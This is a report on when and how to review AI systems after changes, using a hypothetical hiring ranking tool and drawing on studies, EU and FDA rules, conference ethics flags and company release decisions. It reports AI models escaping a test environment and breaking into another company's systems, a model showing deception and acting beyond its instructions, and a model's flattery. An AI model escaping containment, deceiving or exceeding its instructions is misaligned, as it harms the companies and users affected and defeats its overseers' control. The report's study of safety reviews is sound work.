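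Roy and colleagues conclude that an organisation must judge readiness for a particular configuration and "scope of delegation", or how much of the decision the organisation hands to the model. A model may be good enough to list an applicant's qualifications but not to choose whom to reject.

The audit compared configurations side by side and did not follow one employer's system over time. It used artificial résumés and involved no recruiters, so it can't show how many people a change would harm in practice. It shows that changing only the model or the form of the answer can change who gets through, so an approval given before such a change is unreliable.

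### Five ways to time a fresh review

*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) compares ways to time reviews by outside evaluators who work inside AI companies with access similar to an employee's. The employer's panel is internal but has much the same choices.

| Timing | For the ranking tool | Main benefit | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ad hoc | The product team requests a review when it thinks one would help | Easy to arrange | The team may ask only when it expects a good result |
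| Periodic | The panel meets every six months | Nobody has to decide whether a review is due | The date may be wrong, and the team can prepare for it |
| Event-based | A new model or a serious incident starts a review | Effort goes where the risk has changed | People may not report the event, or may dispute its importance |
| Unannounced | The panel visits on a day it hasn't disclosed | Reviewers see ordinary working conditions | Visits disrupt work and are hard to arrange |
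| Continuous | A reviewer works alongside the team all year | There are no gaps between reviews | It needs permanent staff, and the reviewer may grow too close to the team |

The harm from a gap between reviews depends on how many people the tool affects. The tool ranks 200,000 applications a year. If a harmful change happens at a random moment, a yearly review will find it after six months on average, when the tool has ranked about 100,000 applications since the change. With a review every three months, the average delay is six weeks, or about 25,000 applications. These figures assume that the first review after the change finds the problem.

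Event-based reviews can be much faster, but they depend on people agreeing that an event has happened. Only the team that runs the system can see many of the triggers, so reviewers rely on that team to report them. Charnock and colleagues warn that even then, the two sides may disagree about whether the event justifies a review or how broad the review should be. If the employer's list includes "a major model update", for example, the product team could describe almost any update as minor. The employer could avoid some of these arguments by having its software notify the panel whenever the model, prompt or permissions change. The panel, rather than the product team, should then decide what kind of review is necessary.

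Some triggers also come too late to prevent the first incident. In 2026, OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Two independent research groups, METR and Redwood Research, then spent six days at OpenAI investigating the models' behaviour. Their review could help prevent another incident. METR's earlier assessment at Anthropic was ad hoc, with only a tentative plan for a follow-up.

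Unannounced visits would be easier for the employer than for a frontier developer, which may have to vet visitors and arrange secure devices. The panel could sit with recruiters one morning and count how many low-ranked applications they open. It would learn less from an unannounced check of stored test results, because those are hard to alter for a visitor.

Charnock and colleagues recommend continuous assessment for frontier developers because their internal systems change so quickly. Where it isn't yet feasible, they would combine periodic reviews with reviews after particular events. They support this with arguments, the two early assessments and examples such as resident inspectors at nuclear power plants, but they don't measure which timing finds the most problems. They accept that continuous assessment may not be worthwhile when a system changes slowly, though they expect this to be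 uncommon among the systems they discuss. For the ranking tool, combining periodic and event-triggered reviews seems more sensible. The event-triggered reviews would catch most configuration changes, and a review every six months would catch gradual changes in applicants and recruiters that nobody reported.

### Substantial modification in the EU

Under the EU's AI Act, the provider of a high-risk system must complete a conformity assessment before the system goes into use. This assessment establishes whether the system meets the Act's requirements. Article 43 requires a new assessment after a "substantial modification", whether the provider plans to distribute the changed system further or the current user keeps using it.

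*Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from CERRE, a European research centre on regulation, explains the definition. The change must come after the system has gone on the market or into use, and the initial assessment must not have foreseen or planned it. The change must also affect the system's compliance with the requirements for high-risk systems or alter the purpose for which the provider assessed it. *Recital 128*, part of the Act's introductory text, gives a new operating system or software architecture as an example of a change that may affect compliance.

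When a system keeps learning in use, changes to it and its performance don't count if the provider determined them in advance and included them in the technical documentation.

CERRE applies the definition to a hypothetical retailer that buys a tool for ranking applicants for entry-level jobs. The retailer later starts using the tool to choose employees for promotion, gives it their attendance and performance records, and adds a feature that analyses videos of candidates. If the initial assessment didn't cover these changes, they are probably a substantial modification. The retailer would then become the provider of the changed system and take on a provider's duties.

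Smaller changes are harder to classify. The retailer might use the tool for all its jobs, retrain it on the latest year of applications, or lower the cut-off through the vendor's settings page. The vendor might replace the underlying language model. Any of these could change who gets an interview, but it is unclear whether any of them meets the definition. Article 96 requires the Commission to issue guidelines on this, and it was still developing them in June 2026.

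A provider has a reason to describe future changes broadly, because changes foreseen in the initial assessment can avoid a reassessment. For recruitment tools, the provider also carries out the conformity assessment itself. The same company could therefore write the list of expected changes, decide that a new change was on it, and skip the reassessment. A regulator might disagree later, but only after the company had used the changed tool on applicants.

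Small updates can also add up to a large change even if none of them is substantial on its own. CERRE suggests that regulators could require a periodic check of the combined effect, but it also wants to exempt routine updates so that the rule doesn't discourage companies from improving their systems. Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft were among the members that supported or contributed to the project, and they would benefit from a narrow rule. The concern about discouraging improvements is still reasonable, since an employer that had to repeat the full assessment after every correction might leave known faults in place.

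A new assessment needn't repeat everything. Under the EU's general guide to product rules, which CERRE uses for comparison, a company doesn't have to redo tests on aspects of the product that the modification didn't affect.

### Changes approved in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can approve some changes to medical devices before they happen. Congress gave it this power in December 2022 by adding section 515C to the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. A manufacturer submits a predetermined change control plan along with its device. If the FDA accepts the plan, the manufacturer can make the planned changes without a new application for each one.

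The FDA's guidance for AI devices, which it finalised in December 2024, recommends three parts:

- a description of the specific changes the manufacturer intends to make
- a protocol for collecting data, retraining the model, testing the result and releasing the update, with criteria the new version must meet
- an assessment of the benefits and risks of the changes and how the protocol controls those risks

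Changes made under the plan should keep the device within its intended use. A company that makes software for finding tumours in adults' scans could plan to retrain the software on images from more scanners, but it couldn't use the plan to turn the software into a test for another disease. If a new version fails the agreed criteria, the company can't release it under the plan.

The employer's panel could use the same method for the ranking tool, even though the tool is not a medical device. It might approve yearly retraining on the latest 12 months of applications, provided that the new version passes the full test suite and recruiters see at least 85% of qualified applicants from each group. The team could then do an ordinary retraining without a panel meeting. The panel should reject a plan as vague as "the team may improve the model as necessary", because it doesn't specify which changes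 are approved.

The limits must be measured from the version that the panel originally approved. Suppose recruiters see 90% of group B's qualified applicants, and the plan lets each retraining lower this figure by up to two percentage points from the previous version. After five retrainings, the figure could be 80%, even though every update followed the plan. If the limit applied to the total fall from the original version, a second two-point fall would break it.

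Even a good plan can miss effects on other systems. In another of CERRE's invented cases, a hospital uses one AI system to estimate the risk of surgery and another to monitor patients afterwards. The second system sets its alarms partly according to the first one's risk score. The first system's provider recalibrates its model under a change control plan, making it more accurate for elderly patients. The alarms may then work less well, although nobody has changed the second system. The employer would have a similar problem if other software automatically invited everyone with a score above 80 to an interview, so its plan should require a test of the whole process.

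### Five changes to the ranking tool

The employer can respond to a change in three ways. It can rerun the test suite, with the panel meeting only if a test fails. It can hold a partial review, in which the panel reopens the parts of the assessment that the change affects. Or it can hold a full review, in which the panel also reconsiders whether the employer should use the tool this way.

| Change | Response | Until the response is complete |
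|---|---|---|
| The supplier updates the model | Partial review | Keep the old model |
| An engineer edits the prompt | Rerun the tests | Keep the old prompt |
| The employer adds a new country | Full review for that country | Continue only in the existing countries |
| The tool starts rejecting applicants unaided | Full review | Leave rejections to recruiters |
| Complaints rise | Partial review | Have recruiters read more of the affected applications |

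A new model can change every score, so the team should begin by running the whole suite and checking the cut-off again. Passing the suite isn't quite enough, because the team chose many of the tests with the old model's weaknesses in mind. The panel should look at the applicants whose scores changed most and ask for new tests if those applicants have something in common. It doesn't need to reconsider the tool's purpose, which hasn't changed. All this depends on keeping the old model available for a few weeks, so the employer should put that in its contract with the supplier.

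Prompt edits are too frequent for a panel to discuss each one, but they still need the full test suite. In the hiring audit, adding a few rules to the instructions greatly reduced the number of unauthorised requests that succeeded, and a careless edit could remove that protection. An edit that changes the hiring rule also needs a partial review. For example, asking the model to keep its explanations short requires only the tests, but telling it to ignore experience from more than ten years ago calls for a partial review because it could disadvantage parents and older applicants.

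A new country has different languages, qualifications, laws and recruiters, and may have groups that the original panel never considered. Roy and colleagues tested surnames associated with protected castes because they were studying hiring in India, but a test suite written for another country would probably leave those surnames out. The panel would therefore learn little about the new applicants from rerunning the old tests. It should start again by asking whom the tool could harm there, and run a shadow test on local applications before recruiters see any scores. The approval for the original country can stand as long as the model and settings used there stay the same.

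If the tool starts rejecting people unaided, the employer has handed it more of the decision, even though the model, prompt and data may be unchanged and every existing test could still pass. A recruiter could previously notice a good applicant at rank 600, but now nobody will look. The employer may also have replaced a score with a yes-or-no answer, which was the less sensitive form in the audit. The panel has to decide whether a machine should make this decision, how applicants can appeal and who will correct mistakes. It could refuse the change or order a switchback to an earlier readiness level. Canada's directive would also require a department to update its assessment after such a change in functionality.

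This change can also happen while the software stays the same. If recruiters used to open 10% of the applications ranked below 100 and now open almost none, the tool is in effect rejecting those applicants. The employer should track that percentage and treat a large fall as a trigger for the same full review.

Complaints are harder to interpret because their number varies by chance. If the employer normally receives 20 a month and they arrive independently, the standard deviation is about √20, or 4.5. A month with 24 complaints is unremarkable, but more than 33, three standard deviations above the average, would be rare. The employer should adjust this limit when the number of applications changes, and should not wait to reach it if a single complaint describes something serious.

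When complaints rise, the panel should read them, look for a shared group, job or date, and have the team write a test for the suspected cause. Rerunning the existing tests would be a poor substitute, because the tool has already passed them and the complaints may concern something they don't cover. If applicants object to the purpose itself, for example because the tool favours people who resemble past recruits, a new test won't settle the matter and the panel should hold a full review.

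## Do staged reviews change what is released?

An employer could hold every review described so far and still release the same ranking tool it would have without them. Most research on whether reviews make a difference is based on interviews with the people who conduct them. Less of it is based on what authors, companies or public bodies changed afterwards.

### What people in industry report

*What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews 161 studies, published between 2019 and August 2025, of how people who build AI in companies deal with issues such as fairness, privacy and safety. The researchers began with 45 papers they already knew, searched several databases, and then followed citations until they found nothing new. Five of the nine researchers work at Microsoft, and all nine have published studies of this kind, so they know the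 field well but were partly reviewing their own work.

In the collection, 106 papers used interviews, with an average of 27 participants. Surveys appeared in 28 papers and workshops in 26, and some papers combined methods. Only two ran controlled experiments. The collection is good evidence of what staff believe and say they do, but much weaker evidence of what happens to products. An engineer may sincerely report that her team now tests for bias early, but the interviewer still won't know whether the product treats anyone more fairly.

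Staff report earlier and more regular testing. In studies from before about 2022, many teams had never tested for fairness, and the teams that had tested often did so because of a public complaint or one determined employee. Some developers found biases "by happenstance". Since 2023, more studies have described established procedures inside companies. In several studies from 2024 and 2025, teams examine their training data and ask who might be harmed while still defining the problem.

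Some of this shift may come from differences in who took part. For example, a 2024 survey found more concern about fairness than a 2019 one, but the two had different samples. One researcher avoided this problem by interviewing the same 26 people in 2020 and 2023, and the interviewees also thought the industry was taking AI ethics more seriously. Their answers are still evidence about attitudes, not about what companies release. Most of the 161 studies concern older kinds of machine learning, and Deng and colleagues think it is unclear whether the findings apply to companies that build generative AI.

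The barriers have changed less. More than 120 of the papers mention that companies give this work lower priority than other AI development. Ethics staff often have to work within product teams' timetables, and in two recent studies they blamed unrealistic deadlines for superficial bias tests. Managers in several other studies resisted the work when it would cost money or delay a launch. Startups are even less able to do it, since many are struggling to survive.

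Most of the available tools evaluate a model's outputs, and staff have much less help with defining the problem or labelling the data. Companies usually involve users only after they have settled the main features. A panel that met at the test stage would therefore have plenty of measurements, but might struggle to trace a bad result to an early decision. It might also receive an outdated assessment, because staff find it hard to keep documents current when the model changes quickly.

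Deng and colleagues conclude that this work lasts longer when companies build it into existing product reviews and launch gates than when it runs alongside them. Their conclusion supports attaching ethics reviews to gates that a project has to pass anyway, although it rests on the same interviews.

### What authors change after an ethics flag

*Governing AI Research Through Peer Review* (Nishi, Laprevotte and colleagues, 2026) compares documents to see what people did after an ethical objection. It covers submissions to the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a large machine learning conference where reviewers can tick a box to flag an ethical concern. Of 47,893 submissions, 2,498 were flagged, and 1,857 of those were later rejected or withdrawn. The researchers searched for later public versions of these 1,857 papers, read each likely match, and confirmed 446 matches.

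They then looked at whether the authors had changed the part of the work that the reviewer objected to.

| Change in the later version | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| No observable change | 217 | 48.7% |
| Mainly the wording | 153 | 34.3% |
| Both procedures and methods | 57 | 12.8% |
| Mainly procedures, such as consent or data access | 14 | 3.1% |
| Mainly methods, such as data or evaluation | 5 | 1.1% |

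In 83% of cases, the authors did not change their methods or procedures. Some added a paragraph on possible harms but kept the same dataset. In the other 17%, they made changes such as removing identifying information, adding safety tests or restricting who could download the data.

The researchers also read the full review histories of 25 papers. Authors often made concessions while the reviewers could still raise their scores, then left those concessions out of the next version. Usually only one of the three to five reviewers had mentioned the ethical concern. Three authors agreed to an interview. One of them, who compared peer review to a "coin flip", had rewritten the introduction and abstract but changed little in the methods or results.

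The 17% figure may be too low, because some authors may have abandoned a project after a flag and never published another version. If this happened to 100 of the roughly 1,400 papers without a confirmed later version, the share with a real response would be 32%. The figure could also be too high, since authors sometimes change a method for unrelated reasons. Some flags needed no change because the authors already had suitable safeguards. The study also did not compare ethics flags with technical criticism. If authors rarely change their methods after any kind of criticism, the ethics flags may have been no less effective than other comments.

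Like Bernstein and colleagues, Nishi and colleagues think conference reviews come too late, when most of the research is done. They suggest that conferences require a short ethics submission first and keep the later review for broader criticism. Authors who submitted a flagged paper elsewhere would also have to disclose the earlier flags confidentially. The results show that late flags seldom changed the research, but not whether early flags would have done better, because none of these authors went through an early review.

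Like paper authors, product teams have done most of the work before a late review and have a reason to promise whatever will get them through it. But a rejected author can submit the paper to another conference, whose reviewers know nothing about the flag. The ranking tool's team can't take the tool to another employer, and the next panel can read the project card. An internal panel can also hold the tool until the team has made the change, while conference reviewers lose their influence once the paper is rejected.

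For the employer, the risk comes after approval. If the team promises at Level 7 to reduce the penalty for employment gaps "in the next version", it may drop the promise once the tool is in use, just as the authors did, unless somebody has the job of checking. Conditional approval in academic publishing would be a closer match than the ICLR study, which follows only papers that were rejected or withdrawn. NeurIPS, another large machine learning conference, accepted several papers in 2021 subject to ethical conditions.

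### Late certificates and limited pilots

Companies can also seek a trust mark, a certificate that an AI product or the way a company develops it meets certain standards. In *A Critical Analysis of Trustworthy AI Tools, Mark Frameworks*, Papademas, Ziouvelou and colleagues (2026) analysed a catalogue from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) that listed 938 tools for trustworthy AI in July 2025, of which 24 were marks. The marks most often covered testing and validation, or operation and monitoring. Far fewer covered planning, design or data collection.

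Papademas and colleagues worry that developers will find serious flaws when it is too late or too expensive to fix them. The concern is reasonable, though late checks are partly to be expected from a certificate, since a buyer wants to know about the finished product. A mark that required a bias test while the team could still retrain the model would be more useful than one awarded the week before launch, but both would count as "Verify & Validate" in the catalogue.

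The analysis relies on the OECD's own labels and counts what trust marks cover. It doesn't measure whether certified products are better. An employer that buys a ranking tool with a trust mark might learn that someone tested it, but probably not whether anyone questioned the choice to predict past hiring decisions.

The two school projects in *Beyond Model Readiness* are a better example of reviews that limited a release. The tool that estimates children's measurements from photographs had reached about a dozen schools, and the team chose not to expand faster because the training data covered too few types of schools and communities. The reading tool was still in a limited pilot. Before it could expand, the reviewers also wanted a comparison with the existing screening method, limits on how long schools kept the recordings, and a plan for continuing the work if the leadership changed.

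These decisions affected how many children the tools assessed, so the reviews did more than produce documents. However, school permissions and the school calendar also delayed the photograph project, so it might have expanded slowly even without the reviews. There was no similar unreviewed project to compare it with.

*Beyond Model Readiness* recommends assessing the institution before a pilot begins and revisiting the assessment each time the project might expand. The possible decisions include a limited pilot as well as full approval or refusal. Having the option of a limited pilot could make a panel more willing to act on a concern. If the ranking tool's panel could only approve or refuse, it might approve a tool with a moderate problem because cancelling a year's work seemed excessive. A pilot in one region would let the panel protect most applicants while it learned more.

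### Pressure from a launch date

*Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023), an interview study of ethics staff at technology companies, reports that product teams often asked for advice after training a model but before deploying it. This could be close to when *Technology Readiness Levels for Machine Learning Systems* recommends an ethics discussion. At these companies, though, teams then rushed to correct problems just before the deadline, if they could correct them at all.

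The launch date was the main obstacle. A panel that finds a flaw in the ranking tool six weeks before a fixed launch may have time to change the screen but not to collect new data, which it could request if the date were not fixed. Money matters too. One participant in *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* wondered whether a team would have the funds to replace a dataset that turned out to be problematic. Product managers, who controlled the resources, usually held the power.

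*Minimum Viable Ethics* (2024), another interview study, describes similar limits. Product teams made the final decision, and four participants had seen them make decisions about ethics without consulting the ethics team. One participant's colleagues couldn't test the version of a system that customers would use. Five participants said it was impractical to prevent every problem or mentioned a "release and review" approach, in which a company deals with some problems after launch. That approach is sometimes sensible because no team can foresee everything, but it also gives a team an easy reason to postpone a repair it could make now.

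Interviews like these probably attract people with complaints, and they mostly leave out product managers' views. A manager might reply that some ethics advice arrives late because the ethics team is slow, or that the proposed change would not have helped. Still, the accounts agree with the much larger collection that Deng and colleagues reviewed.

Public reporting shows companies both disclosing less and delaying products for safety. In April 2025, OpenAI released its GPT-4.1 models without a system card. It said GPT-4.1 was "not a frontier model" and so would not get a separate card, according to TechCrunch's *OpenAI ships GPT-4.1 without a safety report* (2025). OpenAI may still have run the safety tests, but outsiders had less chance to check them.

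Three months later, OpenAI postponed an open-weight model about a week before its planned launch because the team wanted more time for safety tests. The Decoder's *OpenAI delays release of open-weight model indefinitely over safety concerns* (2025) quotes a manager explaining, "This one can't be deprecated", meaning OpenAI could not withdraw the model once people had downloaded it. The company set no new date at first, which gave the testers more freedom to act on what they found.

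In September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had been due in October (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*). OpenAI's head of safety systems said that the model showed high levels of deception and was willing to go beyond its instructions without checking with the user. A review can therefore stop a scheduled release, even at a company with strong commercial reasons to release new models.

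Some delays have little to do with a scheduled internal review. Stan (2026, *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release*) reported that the US government asked OpenAI in June 2026 to stagger the release of GPT-5.6 over security concerns. In August, according to Axios (2026, *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*), Anthropic insisted that its safeguards were solid enough for it to continue without slowing down. On 30 November, its chief executive announced a pause in the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*).

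Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that Anthropic's shares rose on the news of the pause. A delay may therefore cost a company less than its managers fear, though a small firm that needs the income from its next product could not count on the same reaction.

These cases are poor evidence of how often reviews succeed, because the public hears about cancelled models but rarely about concerns that managers overruled or small fixes that nobody announced.

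### When reviews become paperwork

In several of the studies that Deng and colleagues collected, staff who carry out reviews worried that a shortage of time and money was turning their work into a "check-the-box" exercise. One study found that developers ran all the fairness measures in a software package without understanding them, then picked measures that made the model look fair. The ranking tool's team could also report correct numbers chosen to make the tool look fair.

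The problem predates AI, and Deng and colleagues compare it to what legal scholars call "symbolic compliance", in which a company adopts the procedures that a law seems to require without changing much else. For example, companies responded to US anti-discrimination law by creating formal personnel procedures, which courts could treat as evidence of good faith even when working practices had stayed the same. Similarly, an employer that had completed seven ethics reviews might look careful in court, regardless of how applicants had been treated.

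More reviews can make this worse if the number of experts stays the same. Meta automated its risk reviews partly in response to this kind of workload. An employer can't tell whether its reviews are useful just by counting how many products they change, because a panel that has asked for no changes in a year may be careless or may be working with careful teams.

The employer could test the panel directly. For one review, someone outside the team could prepare realistic documents and results for an imaginary tool, with five serious flaws hidden in them. If the panel found only one of the flaws, its earlier approvals would deserve less trust. The panel would need to know that such exercises happen, but not when.

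One remedy is to give reviewers the power to stop a release. Some companies have set up internal boards to review algorithms, but Deng and colleagues found that these were rare and often lacked clear authority. OpenAI introduced a "blocking alignment evaluation process" for GPT-6 Astra, which required the model to pass tests of its behaviour before staff could use it internally. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, writes that safety depends partly on whether developers are "willing (or required)" to hold a model back. Whether the hold is voluntary or required matters because a company that blocks its own release can also remove the block. For the ranking tool, the employer could require the board of directors' approval for any release that the panel had refused.

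A panel can also stop a product before anyone has test results. OpenAI dropped a planned adult chatbot feature in March 2026 after an internal advisory group objected that users might become emotionally dependent on it, according to the news site Parameter. OpenAI dropped its Sora video app at about the same time, so the objections may not have been the only reason.

Another remedy is to fix the criteria in advance. OpenAI had defined a "critical" level of cyberattack ability, which a model reaches if it meets either of two conditions:

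- It can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected, real-world critical systems without human help.
- It can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a general goal.

In August 2026, OpenAI could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra had reached this level. The company expanded its safety tests and paused internal work that didn't meet stricter security rules, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). OpenAI later confirmed that Astra had reached the level and released it in September, first to a limited set of organisations. Only a small group of trusted testers could use its strongest cyberattack abilities, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026).

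So the criterion changed when and how OpenAI released the model, but did not prevent the release. OpenAI also had to judge how many systems count as "many". The 20-place limit in the employment-gap test is more precise, but the employer would still need a rule for harms that no required test covers, like the flattery in OpenAI's GPT-4o update.

The employer could also publish its results so that outsiders could see whether the team had answered the panel's concerns, especially if it listed each concern beside the change it led to. Deng and colleagues recommend that, instead of longer reports, regulators ask for this kind of evidence, such as reasons for trade-offs and proof that a company acted on the risks it found. But if publication is voluntary, the employer could decide that its tool is too minor to report on, as OpenAI decided that GPT-4.1 didn't need a system card.

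### Comparing reviews at different stages

None of these studies compares the same review at different stages of development. Nishi and colleagues studied only late reviews, and the interview studies record what people remember about reviews that differed in many other ways. A company might find early reviews more effective only because it held them for its most careful teams. The earlier calculation of a review's value depended most on the share of flaws the review finds and the cost of repairing them, and both figures are still guesses.

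A large company could run an experiment to find out whether staged reviews change what it releases. Every product would have the usual design review. The company would then randomly schedule each product's main ethics review for either when the test suite first runs or two weeks before launch. People who didn't know each product's group would count changes to the products, ignoring changes to the documents. They would also compare complaints and measured harms after release, because a change is not always an improvement.

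If the late review led to a real change in 30% of products and the earlier one in 50%, the company would need about 90 products in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Microsoft handled more than 450 Sensitive Use cases in a year, so an experiment of this size is feasible, at least for the largest companies. The experiment should exclude products that could cause severe harm, and any serious flaw noticed before the scheduled review would still need immediate attention.

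A smaller employer could keep a log of each flaw, recording the stage at which someone found it, the cost of the repair, and whether the team made it. After a few products, the log would replace some of the guesses in the calculation with real figures. It would not settle when reviews should happen, because a flaw found late may have been harder to find.
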